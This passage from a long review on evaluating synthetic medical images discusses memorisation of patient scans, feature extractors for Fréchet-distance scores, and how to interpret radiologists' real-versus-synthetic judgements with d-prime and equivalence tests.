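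They recommend a permutation test that also uses real images held out of training. The test counts the generated images that are extremely close to a training image and subtracts the number extremely close to a held-out image. It then shuffles the "training" and "held-out" labels many times, recalculating the difference each time. If the generator hasn't memorised anything, the original difference should look like the shuffled ones. The test flagged none of the 24 generators and detected all four that clearly copied. A hospital could use it by training on a random half of its patients and holding out the rest, though with only 100 pneumothorax cases it could hardly spare about half of them.

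### Copies in medical diffusion models

Medical studies use a looser definition of a copy and have found a great deal of copying. Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023) reported it in models trained on scans of the heart's arteries and the knee (*Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*). *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* extended the work to brain MRI and chest radiographs.

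The researchers trained a network to give similar features to altered versions of one scan and different features to different scans. For each training image, they then found the most similar image in a set of real scans that were not used to train the generator. They set a threshold at the 95th percentile of these similarities, and counted a synthetic image as a copy if its similarity to any training image exceeded this threshold.

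On average, the diffusion models had memorised 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies. For the model trained on 10,000 chest radiographs, the figures were 32.6% and 54.5%. These figures include some false alarms. When the researchers ran the same check on radiographs not used in training, it flagged 5.9% of them as memorised. That rate rose to 9.5% when they doubled the number of synthetic images, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a close match by chance.

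Two experts also examined 50 of the flagged radiographs, and each rejected six of the matches. One expert judged only 6 to be exact copies, apart from changes such as rotation or brightness, and the other judged 13 to be. The remaining matches had small structural differences, such as missing vessels or medical devices. The studies' different definitions of a copy help explain why this one found widespread copying with 10,000 training images while Majhi and Bagchi found almost none with 1,000. Their models, image sizes and training times also differed.

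FID was not a useful warning of memorisation. For the radiographs, it stopped improving after about 33,000 training updates, but the number of memorised patients kept rising. Developers who keep training in the hope of a slightly better FID may therefore be increasing the privacy risk.

More training data lowered the share of patients memorised but raised the number. When each radiograph appeared equally often in training, models trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 radiographs memorised about 2,700, 3,300 and 3,500 of them. Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the training images had a larger effect, reducing the share of memorised radiographs from 32.6% to 5.6%, about the same as the false-alarm rate. But this technique sometimes blurred small structures, and it reduced copying much less for the knee and heart scans.

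A generator may be especially likely to memorise the hospital's pneumothorax cases. Scardace and colleagues review evidence that generators are more likely to memorise small classes and duplicated images. Only 100 of the 10,000 radiographs show a collapsed lung, which makes this a very small class, and several follow-up X-rays of one patient would act much like duplicates.

### Validity and privacy

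Copies make a synthetic dataset less valid for several uses. If 5,000 synthetic radiographs are variations on 100 patients, they add far less variety than radiographs of 5,000 different patients would. Testing a detector on them can also inflate its score if it was trained on images of the same 100 patients.

The privacy risk remains even if the hospital removes every name, because someone who matches a patient's scan to a synthetic copy can learn the diagnosis on the copy's label. Scardace and colleagues cite earlier work that re-identified patients with 100% accuracy from the shape of their brains on MRI. They add that US health privacy law offers little specific guidance on generators that memorise their training data.

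Detectors for copied scans are improving. Scardace and colleagues' own tool, DeepSSIM++, is trained to estimate the structural similarity (SSIM) of two brain scans without aligning them first. SSIM responds weakly to blur, which is a disadvantage when judging quality but helps here because a blurred copy can still identify someone. On deliberately shifted and altered scans, the tool's F1 score, which accounts for both missed copies and false alarms, was on average 46 percentage points higher than those of competing methods. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) reports that its index detected exact, noisy and intensity-altered copies of MRI scans perfectly, but was less effective after geometric changes.

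A generator can also produce a new picture of a real patient, such as the same chest in a slightly different position. Copy detectors often miss these. *LCMem* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise both copies and people. It detected 69.6% of degraded copies but only 20.6% of degraded new images of a known person. The best competing method detected 6.3% of those new images. Finding no copies with a copy detector is therefore weak evidence that nobody can recognise a patient.

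The hospital could delete the images that a detector flags and ask radiologists to compare the closest remaining pairs. It could also train the generator with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much the generator can learn from any one patient. Xing and colleagues warn that this can greatly reduce fidelity. Sharing the generator itself is riskier than sharing a checked set of images, because outsiders could keep generating images until a copy appeared.

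## Which features should be used to judge medical images?

Every score that compares sets of images depends on its feature extractor, and the choice of extractor can matter more than the formula. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ranked generators of photographs by the standard Fréchet distance, a version corrected for sample size, and a distance like KID. The three formulas gave almost the same ranking when they used the same features, but changing the features changed the ranking.

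FID extracts image features with Inception, a network trained on photographs. Nothing in that training favoured features that respond to the faint edge of a collapsed lung. But scans and photographs both contain edges, textures and shapes, so only testing can show whether features learned from photographs work on scans.

### The candidates

One option is to keep training on photographs but change how the network learns. Inception is supervised, meaning it learned from images with category labels. SwAV, DINO and DINOv2 are self-supervised. They learned from unlabelled images, partly by giving similar features to altered versions of the same picture. Their features are less tied to a fixed list of categories.

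Developers can also train the network on medical scans instead of photographs. RadImageNet is a public collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images with labels for anatomy and disease. RadFID is a Fréchet distance that uses an Inception network trained on this collection instead of ImageNet. M3-Score uses RadioDINO, a network trained on the same scans without the labels.

Radiomic features need no training. They are fixed formulas for properties such as average brightness, variance and texture. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* gives the formula for one texture measure, called contrast:

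contrast = Σ (i − j)² P(i, j)

Here P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs with grey levels i and j. Perfectly uniform tissue has a contrast of 0. If half the pairs match and the other half differ by two grey levels, the contrast is 2. Features like this let a developer say exactly how two sets of scans differ, which is rarely possible with Inception's 2,048 unnamed features.

### Sixteen generators and five readers

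In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2024) tested whether RadImageNet features agree with experts better than ImageNet features do. They trained 16 StyleGAN2 generators, four on each of four datasets: chest X-rays, liver CT scans, brain tumour MRI scans and MRI films of the beating heart. Within a dataset, the generators differed only in augmentation, a family of techniques for training on limited data. One used none, and the other three used ADA, APA and DiffAugment respectively.

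The researchers computed Fréchet distances with 11 extractors. Four network designs, including Inception, came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on RadImageNet. The other three networks (SwAV, DINO and a Swin Transformer) were trained only on ImageNet. Five medically qualified specialists then rated the realism of 20 images per generator, half of them real, on a scale from 1 to 3.

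The table shows the results for two datasets. The rating gap is the average realism rating of the real images minus that of the generated ones, so a negative gap means the readers found the generated images more realistic. The distances come from the two versions of Inception and are multiples of the distance between two halves of the real data. Lower is better in every column.

| Augmentation | Chest: rating gap | Chest: ImageNet | Chest: RadImageNet | Liver: rating gap | Liver: ImageNet | Liver: RadImageNet |
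|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 12.53 | 140 | 0.68 | 1.48 | 3.67 |
| ADA | 0.28 | 8.90 | 660 | 0.52 | 1.24 | 1.89 |
| APA | 0.24 | 17.58 | 280 | 0.82 | 1.37 | 2.22 |
| DiffAugment | −0.16 | 7.68 | 280 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 4.67 |

For the liver, the readers found DiffAugment's images the most realistic, and all seven ImageNet extractors also ranked DiffAugment first. Three of the four RadImageNet extractors ranked it last, and the fourth ranked it third. For the heart, all seven ImageNet extractors ranked the generators in the same order as the readers did. The brain scans provided little information, because the readers rated the real and generated images almost equally for all four generators.

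The chest X-ray results are less clear than the paper suggests, because one group of experts supports the ImageNet ranking of the models and another partly supports the RadImageNet ranking. Three radiologists looked at 35 generated radiographs from each model and ranked DiffAugment first, followed by ADA, no augmentation and APA. All seven ImageNet extractors gave the same order. But the five readers' ratings put ADA last, as did all four RadImageNet extractors (one in a tie). The readers made only 50 judgements of generated images per model, so the small difference between their ratings of ADA and APA means little.

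Woodland and colleagues also report that the SwAV-based distance "significantly correlated" with the readers' ratings across all 16 models. The correlation was 0.475, but its p-value of .064 was above their stated significance threshold of .05. They told the conference's reviewers that they had pooled the raw distances from all four datasets. The correlation therefore partly reflects differences between datasets, such as generated livers looking less convincing than generated brains, and not just between generators of the same kind of image. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* nevertheless repeats that the correlation was statistically significant.

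The rankings, which are better evidence than the correlation, show that training a network on medical images does not in itself make its features a better guide to realism. Woodland and colleagues suggest that networks trained to detect disease may concentrate on small regions of an image. They add that RadImageNet came from a single radiology facility and contains no chest X-rays or films of the heart. Missing types of scan can't be the whole explanation, because the networks trained on RadImageNet did worse on liver CT than on the heart, even though it includes about 300,000 CT scans. On the heart images, all four networks correctly ranked the generator without augmentation last, and one reproduced the readers' full order.

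### GANs and diffusion models

One reviewer objected that the findings might not apply to generators other than StyleGAN2. Woodland and colleagues replied that a Fréchet distance is calculated from images, so the type of generator should make little difference. The study by Stein and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. It covered 41 generators, including GANs and diffusion models, trained on four sets of photographs. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers about whether an image was real or fake, and the researchers ranked the generators by how often people were wrong.

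Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, yet GANs often had better FIDs. Outside CIFAR-10, the simplest dataset, no common score based on Inception correlated strongly with the participants' errors. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 largely removed the disagreement. FID also measures variety, but Stein and colleagues found that differences in variety did not explain the diffusion models' worse FIDs.

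Inception's features can therefore rank similar GANs correctly, as they did for the heart, but still rank a GAN above a diffusion model whose images are more realistic. This fits Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' earlier finding that FID is more reliable for adjusting one model than for comparing different designs. A hospital choosing between a GAN and a diffusion model would have good reason to check the result with DINOv2. However, the participants judged photographs, including faces and bedrooms, so the study doesn't establish that DINOv2's features suit scans. There is little reason to prefer SwAV, which did relatively poorly in the same study and has only a p-value of .064 in its favour on medical images.

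### The Fréchet Radiomic Distance

Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, used radiomic features instead of a network. Their program first makes filtered copies of each image that separate coarse patterns from fine ones. It then measures brightness and texture across the whole image, which gives 464 features in all. It standardises each feature using the real reference images, so that no feature dominates just because its values are large. The score is

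FRD = log √D

where D is the Fréchet distance between the standardised features of the real and generated images, calculated with the same formula as FID. The root and the logarithm make the numbers smaller but don't affect which generator scores best.

FRD remained stable with as few as 10 images, while FID and RadFID changed greatly. Konz and colleagues think this is because a few features account for most of the distance. In one set of translated spine scans, 37 features accounted for half the total change. This stability would help the hospital with its 100 pneumothorax cases, but errors in the other features might barely affect the score.

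In the main tests, six programs translated scans from one type to another, such as from spine MRI to CT. Models trained on real scans of the target type then performed tasks on the translated scans, such as outlining tumours or bones. If a distance is a good guide to usefulness, these models should perform better when the distance is lower, so distance and performance should be negatively correlated.

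In a separate test, two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist rated the realism of 90 generated mammograms. A good distance should again correlate negatively with the ratings. The table gives the results after the researchers subtracted the readers' ratings of comparable real mammograms.

| Score | All tasks | Outlining only, without abdominal scans | Realism of mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
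| FRD | −0.43 | −0.58 | −0.44 |
| Earlier version of FRD | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.66 |
| RadFID | −0.36 | −0.70 | +0.67 |
| FID | −0.17 | −0.34 | +0.32 |

FRD had the best average over all tasks, but RadFID better predicted how well models could outline structures. Konz and colleagues left the abdominal scans out of that comparison because their correlations were low. Each correlation in the averages comes from only six translation programs. With six points, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, about 43% of the time, so the gap between −0.43 and −0.36 is not good evidence that FRD is better. These correlations also measure how closely the points follow a straight line, so taking the logarithm of FRD but not of FID or RadFID makes the comparison somewhat uneven.

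FID failed more clearly on the spine scans. It ranked a program called MUNIT first, but when a model outlined the bones in MUNIT's images, the overlap with the reference outlines was only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst of the six programs. A program called CUT had the best overlap, 0.28, and both FRD and RadFID ranked it first, while FID ranked it second to last. FRD's ranking was also flawed, since it put GcGAN a close second despite an overlap of only 0.13. None of the translations was good, as the same model achieved 0.95 on real CT.

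The mammogram results are weaker than they look. Before the adjustment for real mammograms, FRD's correlation with the ratings was about −0.65. This figure is also based on six points, one for each combination of breast view and image source, and unrelated quantities would give a correlation that strong about 16% of the time. The researchers also compared every group of 15 generated mammograms with the same mixed set of 90 real ones. A group of realistic images could therefore have a large distance because its view or source was unusual in the mixture.

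FRD's features are also very sensitive to the scanner. They separated breast MRI scans from two manufacturers perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, while features from ImageNet and RadImageNet did no better than chance (0.43 and 0.35). Two radiologists on the research team said such differences were much harder to see than differences between types of scan. A hospital could use this sensitivity to detect unfamiliar images before they reach a diagnostic model. But it also means that FRD can penalise a synthetic scan for fine texture that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Konz and colleagues suggest that the earlier version matched the adjusted ratings better because it lacked features for detail that people can barely see.

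### Realism and disease

The results for RadImageNet seem contradictory because the studies used different standards. Its features did badly when judged on realism, both in the study by Woodland and colleagues and on the mammograms, but did well when judged on whether a model could outline anatomy.

RadImageNet features also capture signs of disease well. In *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of several networks without changing the networks. The ImageNet and RadImageNet networks were both ResNet50s. For detecting a torn knee ligament on MRI, the RadImageNet features gave an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.889 for ImageNet. The gap was similar for a torn meniscus (0.940 against 0.865) and small for breast ultrasound (0.924 against 0.910), while ImageNet did better on thyroid ultrasound (0.752 against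 0.684). These tasks came from RadImageNet's own evaluation, which may have favoured it. A network trained only on brain MRI did worse than ImageNet's ResNet50 on all four tasks, so the body parts in the training images matter.

How a network learns may matter as much as which images it learns from. When Nishankar and colleagues tried to separate real brain MRI scans from generated ones, they got an AUC of 0.819 with RadioDINO's features and 0.555 with Inception's. RadioDINO was trained on the same collection as the networks that failed on liver CT, but without the disease labels, which suggests that the labels may have caused the failure rather than the scans. RadioDINO still needs a test like the one by Woodland and colleagues, because features that separate real images from generated ones may not rank generators as experts would.

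Training can also make features insensitive to changes that a quality score should detect. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) compared Inception with five networks trained on microscope images of tissue. They altered the images in 25 ways and scaled each network's responses from 0, for the alteration that changed its features least, to 1, for the one that changed them most. Blurring scored 0.42 for Inception but only 0.03 for Virchow2, a network trained on 3.1 million tissue slides. Insensitivity to blur probably helps with diagnosis, because real slides vary in focus, but it is a drawback when scoring generated images.

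In the same study, the distance between two halves of one collection of real tissue images ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 across the six networks. Dividing each network's distances by this baseline made the results more comparable, but they still differed. The distance between two tissue collections was 16 to 17 times the baseline for three networks and 7 to 8 times for the other three.

The extractor also affected the comparison of two tissue generators, CytoSyn and PixCell. CytoSyn had the lower distance with five of the six extractors. Its lead was large with a network called CONCH (1.42 times the baseline, against 2.52 for PixCell) but small with Inception.

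### When developers choose the extractor

Developers who are free to choose an extractor can pick one that favours their own generator. Suppose two generators are equally good, and each of six extractors is equally likely to favour either one. If the extractors' results were independent, a developer who tried all six would have a 98% chance of finding at least one that favoured their own generator. Real extractors often agree, which lowers this chance, but readers can't correct for results that the developer left out.

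Some developers train a private extractor on the same images as their generator. Woodland and colleagues object that this lets developers shape the score used to evaluate their own work and prevents anyone else from checking it. But in their reply to the reviewers, they accept that a self-supervised network trained on the generator's own dataset may give the most accurate rankings. Developers could have this advantage without the secrecy if they published the extractor and tested it against an independent standard before using it.

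A developer can also train a generator to improve the score directly. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) describes fine-tuning medical generators to reduce the Fréchet distance in a chosen network's features. After such training, a lower distance in those features is weak evidence of better images, as with Yang and colleagues' ImageNet generator.

Reporting distances from several feature extractors makes it harder to present only the most favorable result. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025), for example, gives distances based on both CLIP and a network trained to classify chest X-rays. Developers should also choose the extractors before they see the results, and use at least one that played no part in training the generator.

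### Agreement with readers is not enough

Researchers often validate a feature extractor by checking whether its distances agree with experts' impressions of realism. This is reasonable if the score is meant to replace those impressions. But it is circular to cite the score as independent evidence that the images are medically correct, because the experts judged only how real the images looked.

In the study by Woodland and colleagues, the five readers rated DiffAugment's chest X-rays as more realistic than real ones, and DiffAugment ranked first with every ImageNet extractor. Yet a thoracic radiologist found subtle mistakes in the generated support devices and central lines (tubes that doctors place in large veins). A similar mistake in a chest drain could be serious for the hospital's pneumothorax detector, which has to learn to distinguish a collapsed lung from the tube that treats it.

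The hospital could instead test extractors on real radiographs with known diagnoses. If 25 of its 100 pneumothorax patients have no drain, it could measure the distance between their radiographs and radiographs taken from the same angle of 25 healthy patients of similar age, then the distance between radiographs from two groups of 25 healthy patients. If the features respond to a collapsed lung, the first distance should be clearly larger. Leaving out patients with drains keeps an extractor from passing just because its features respond to tubes. With so few images, the hospital should use an unbiased score such as KID and repeat the comparison with different healthy patients to see how much the distances vary by chance.

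## What does it show when radiologists cannot tell synthetic images from real ones?

Many researchers treat radiologists' judgements as the final test of a generator. In *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs*, Jang, Bae and colleagues (2023) call the visual Turing test "the only viable solution" for fairly evaluating synthetic medical images, because scores such as FID don't account for what the images mean. They gave the test to six radiologists and concluded that radiologists could not tell generated chest radiographs from real ones. Yet two of the six sorted about 90% of the images correctly. Such conclusions usually come from how researchers design and score the test.

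### What the readers have to do

In the most common study design, a radiologist sees one image at a time and answers "real" or "synthetic". The answers depend partly on how many synthetic images the radiologist expects. Someone who assumes that they are rare will call fewer images synthetic than someone who assumes that they make up half the set, even if both notice the same oddities.

A paired forced choice avoids this problem. The reader sees a real image beside a synthetic one and must pick the synthetic one, so a general reluctance to call images fake can't affect the score. Guessing gives 50% on average. However, radiologists in a hospital don't have a real image to compare with a suspicious radiograph, so the result is weak evidence of how often a fake would go undetected.

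Ratings record how sure the reader is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generation of synthetic ground glass nodules using generative adversarial networks (GANs)*, showed two radiologists and two lung physicians CT images of ground-glass nodules, which are hazy spots in the lung that can be cancerous. Each physician labelled a batch of 25 images as confidently fake, leaning fake, leaning real or confidently real. The physicians thought 19 of the 51 synthetic nodules were real. Because the labels were graded, the researchers could also calculate an AUC of 0.68 for telling the synthetic nodules from the real ones. Realism ratings, like the three-point scale used by Woodland and colleagues, work similarly. Some readers rate more generously than others, so each reader also needs to rate real images as a baseline.

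In diagnostic reading, the reader says what disease the image shows, and researchers compare the answer with the label given to the generator. Of these designs, only this one checks the medical content, and researchers can combine it with the others. *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays* (Prezja, Paloneva and colleagues, 2022) asked 15 specialists to judge whether knee X-rays were authentic and to grade the severity of the arthritis. They were right about authenticity 61% of the time.

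### Sensitivity, specificity and d-prime

Two numbers summarise a single-image test. Sensitivity is the share of synthetic images that readers call synthetic, and specificity is the share of real images that they call real. *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2021) instead uses "specificity" for the share of synthetic images that readers call synthetic. In the paper by Jang and colleagues, the two values are swapped between the text and the table.

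Sensitivity alone can't show whether a reader sees any difference. A reader who calls a random 45% of all images synthetic will catch 45% of the fakes, but will also reject 45% of the real images. A reader who catches 45% of the fakes and rejects only 8% of the real images has clearly noticed something. The discrimination index, d-prime (d′), measures this difference:

d′ = z(share of synthetic images called synthetic) − z(share of real images called synthetic)

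Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula assumes that every image gives the reader some impression of fakeness, and that these impressions form two equally wide bell curves, one for real images and one for synthetic ones. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations.

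The reader answers "synthetic" whenever an image seems synthetic enough to pass a personal threshold. A cautious reader sets the threshold high, catches few fakes and mislabels few real images. With a lower threshold, the reader catches more fakes and mislabels more real images, but d′ stays the same. A d′ of 0 means that the reader can't tell synthetic images from real ones at all. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images and a neutral threshold, a d′ of 1 gives 69% correct answers and a d′ of 2 gives 84%.

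### Four radiologists and 1,280 fakes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, started with 320 real radiographs, each showing an enlarged heart, a pneumothorax, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. They turned the findings in each patient's report into a prompt for two general-purpose models, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. Each model made one image from the prompt alone and another from the prompt plus a normal radiograph of a different person of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists then judged the resulting 1,280 synthetic radiographs, mixed with the 320 real ones, one at a time.

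The radiologists caught 45.0% of the synthetic images and accepted 92.4% of the real ones. Over half the fakes passed, which could easily become a headline about fooled experts. But z(0.450) is −0.13 and z(0.076) is −1.43, so d′ is about 1.3. The readers could discriminate, but they were reluctant to call an image synthetic. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 74% of the fakes and accepted about 74% of the real images. (These figures pool four readers with different thresholds, so they are approximate.)

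Ordinary accuracy would have been especially misleading here. The readers were right about 54.5% of the images, close to a coin toss, but calling every image synthetic would have scored 80%. The researchers hadn't told the readers what proportion of the images were synthetic, and the readers labeled only 38% that way, perhaps because they expected a more even mix.

Synthetic images were harder to detect when the model started from a real radiograph. Readers detected 34.0% of these images, compared with 56.1% of those made from text alone, and d′ fell from about 1.6 to 1.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the real radiograph supplies believable anatomy, noise and shades of grey, so the model only has to add the disease.

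This also makes a pass harder to interpret, because a model that returned the normal radiograph unchanged would produce a convincing image with no disease in it. Readers caught fewer of the image-conditioned fakes from gpt-image-2 than from the Gemini model (30.2% against 37.8%), but gpt-image-2's images were also closer to the normal radiographs they started from (average SSIM of 0.681 against 0.614). The lower detection rate could therefore reflect more skilful editing or just smaller changes. The readers saw the intended finding beside every image, so a missing disease might have made them suspicious, but nobody checked whether the disease was there.

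FID ranked the four groups of synthetic images in the same order as the readers did. From best to worst, the FIDs were 53, 105, 118 and 144, and the readers caught 30%, 38%, 49% and 64% of the fakes. Within every group, however, the pneumothorax images had the lowest FID of the four diseases even though readers caught them most often. Wang and colleagues think the models poorly reproduce the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung. With only 80 real images per disease, these FIDs are rough, but the reversal appeared in all four groups, which is a good reason for the hospital not to rely on FID for its pneumothorax images.

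### Why low agreement doesn't mean guessing

Kappa measures agreement between readers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.31 for the text-only images and 0.13 for the image-conditioned ones. Jang and colleagues found 0.10 and 0.14 in their two tests, and took this poor agreement as a sign that the fakes were hard to tell from real images.

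Readers can agree poorly even when each of them can tell real images from synthetic ones better than chance, though low agreement suggests that a single reader's verdict is unreliable. They may disagree because they set different thresholds for calling an image fake. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one reader caught 324 of the 640 image-conditioned fakes and another caught only 75. Even if the first reader had caught every fake that the second did, their kappa on these images could not have exceeded 0.23. Readers may also look for different things, such as broken ribs or odd blood vessels, and so catch different fakes.

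Average accuracy can hide differences between readers. In the first test by Jang and colleagues, the average was 67%, but individual readers ranged from 46% to 91%. Each judged 100 real and 100 synthetic images, so luck can't explain a score of 91%. One such reader is enough to show that the synthetic images contain visible signs of being fake, even if many other readers miss them. More experienced readers did better in that test, but Park and colleagues found no clear effect of experience on accuracy, so experience is not a reliable way to choose the best readers.

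### Side by side

Wang and colleagues then showed each reader the image-conditioned fakes the reader had missed, each beside the real radiograph whose report had supplied the prompt. Readers picked out the fake in 79.1% of the gpt-image-2 pairs and 84.4% of the Gemini pairs. The most experienced reader, with 20 years of practice, was right in 98% of 362 pairs.

The reader who had caught only 75 fakes was right in 69% of pairs, so the earlier misses probably came partly from a high threshold for calling an image fake. Seeing the images side by side must also have helped, since an overly smooth rib is easier to notice beside a normal one, and the readers had already seen all the images once. The paired results therefore show that most of the missed fakes had visible flaws, but not that the readers could have found those flaws in a single image.

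### Radiologists who don't suspect anything

In most visual Turing tests, readers know that some images are fake. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) also tested readers who didn't know. Seventeen radiologists from six countries assessed the quality of 154 radiographs of various body parts and gave a diagnosis for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated half of the images. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) announced the results in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), and Neuroscience News included the study's abstract in *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

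According to Rheumatology Republic's *AI-generated x-rays now fool radiologists*, the researchers asked the readers at the end of the questionnaire whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) said they had seen AI-generated images. The 41% is a share of radiologists and doesn't show how many fakes any of them noticed, though RSNA's wording, "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", could suggest that they caught 41% of the fakes.

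The researchers then revealed the study's purpose and asked the readers to sort the images. Their accuracy averaged 75%, ranging from 58% to 92%. On a separate set of 110 chest radiographs, half of them from the specialised generator RoentGen, it averaged 70%. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images and a neutral threshold, 75% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35. These readers therefore discriminated about as well as those in the study where experts caught 45% of fakes, although the two percentages look very different. The close match may be partly a coincidence, since the images and readers differed.

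GPT-4o sorted 85% of the first set correctly, so the images probably contained signs that the average radiologist didn't use. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images, so most of them could recognise the findings in a synthetic image without realising it was synthetic.

### Comparing the catch rate with 50%

Some earlier researchers concluded that synthetic images were indistinguishable from real ones because readers correctly identified about half of the synthetic images. Park and colleagues reached this conclusion after showing ten radiologists 150 real and 150 synthetic CT images of the body. The radiologists correctly identified 51.9% of the synthetic images, which was not significantly different from 50%. But their overall accuracy across real and synthetic images was 59.4%, significantly better than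 guessing.

The share of synthetic images that readers catch should be compared with how often the same readers call real images synthetic, which was 33% in this study. Comparing it with 50% is a mistake, because someone who guesses "synthetic" for 20% of images will catch about 20% of the fakes. If 50% were the right comparison, the readers in the study by Wang and colleagues, who caught 45%, would have done worse than chance.

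Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, made the same comparison with five radiologists from three hospitals. Their abstract gives a catch rate of 53.5%, but the radiologists' individual scores imply 57.8%. The table uses the higher figure, though d′ would be similar with either.

| Test | Synthetic images caught | Real images accepted | d′ |
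|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, text only | 56.1% | 92.4% | 1.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, image-conditioned | 34.0% | 92.4% | 1.0 |
| Myong and colleagues | 57.8% | 75.8% | 0.9 |
| Park and colleagues | 51.9% | 66.8% | 0.5 |

The image-conditioned radiographs had the lowest catch rate, but the CT images were the most convincing by d′, because readers who caught half of them also mistook a third of the real scans for synthetic ones. These comparisons between studies are rough because display conditions affect the result. Myong and colleagues, for example, used images of only 256 by 256 pixels, which can hide flaws that would be visible at full size.

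### When fakes are easier to diagnose

Myong and colleagues also asked their radiologists to sort 103 real and 103 synthetic radiographs into four equally common groups: fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart, a lung mass and no findings. The radiologists correctly classified 73.7% of the synthetic images but only 58.6% of the real ones. For enlarged hearts, the figures were 83.5% and 48.3%.

Myong and colleagues conclude that the images contained adequate clinical information. That is reasonable for enlarged hearts and fluid, but the synthetic images don't represent the difficulty of real cases, since readers scored higher on them. The researchers suggest that the generator exaggerated large, distinctive features. Wrong labels on the real images may also explain some of the gap, because algorithms assigned many of those labels.

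Lung masses were a clear exception. The radiologists identified 38.5% of the real masses but only 25.3% of the synthetic ones, about what they would get by choosing at random among the four groups. An average over all diseases would have hidden this. A small pneumothorax is also subtle, so the hospital should check its diagnostic readings separately by disease and by the size of the collapse.

### A 20-image test

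Suppose the hospital shows a radiologist ten real and ten synthetic radiographs, and the radiologist sorts 14 of the 20 correctly. Guessing would produce a score at least this far from 50% about 12% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the radiologist's accuracy runs from about 46% to 88%, which is compatible with both guessing and very good detection. The hospital therefore could not conclude from this test that its synthetic images are indistinguishable from real ones.

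A reader needs 15 correct answers out of 20 to score significantly better than chance. Even a reader whose true accuracy is 70% will miss that threshold 58% of the time. A hospital could therefore make its images more likely to pass by running a smaller test.

Higaki, Kawada and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, with nine cardiologists who each judged ten colour maps of blood flow in the heart. The cardiologists' average accuracy was 61.1%, not significantly above 50%, and the researchers concluded that even skilled cardiologists could not detect the fakes. The study's figures give a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 78% for the average accuracy.

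Six months later, the researchers told the same cardiologists that the colours in the fakes were slightly blurred, and accuracy rose to 80.0%. Practice may have contributed, since there was no comparison group without the hint. Still, the flaw was already visible in the first test, and none of the nine cardiologists had heard of GANs before taking it. Images that pass such a test can therefore fail it once readers learn what to look for.

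To show that readers can't usefully tell synthetic images from real ones, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest departure from guessing that they would consider unimportant. They claim equivalence only if the confidence interval, usually 90%, lies entirely inside the margin. Suppose the hospital uses a paired forced choice and sets the margin at 45% to 55% correct. If readers truly can't tell the images apart, the hospital would need about 860 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. With a margin of 40% to 60%, it would need about 215. Answers from the same reader or about the same image are not independent, so the hospital would need more pairs in practice.

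The margin shouldn't apply to ordinary accuracy in a single-image test. A reader who rarely calls an image fake might catch 10% of the fakes and mislabel 1% of the real images. With equal numbers of each, that reader would be 54.5% accurate and fall within the margin, although d′ would be about 1.0. Using a paired choice, an AUC from confidence ratings or d′ would avoid this mistake.

The margin depends on how the images will be used, so no statistical rule can choose it. To help set it, the hospital could show readers pairs of real radiographs, one from its own scanners and one from another hospital's, and ask which came from elsewhere. If readers are right 60% of the time, then 60% accuracy on synthetic images would indicate a difference about as large as the ordinary one between hospitals, though it might be of a different and more harmful kind. If the images are only meant to train a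 detector, the hospital may not need a margin, since it can test the detector on real patients.

### Fifty copies of one good image

Even a perfect result in a large test would not show that the images are varied. Yamamoto and Higaki (2023) make this objection to the ground-glass nodule study in *Visual Turing test is not sufficient to evaluate the performance*. They agree that a visual Turing test is a suitable way to assess realism, but point out that fooling the readers doesn't guarantee diverse images. If the hospital's generator produced only images of large collapses of the left lung, each could convince a radiologist who saw it by itself, and exact copies of real patients' radiographs would be even more convincing.

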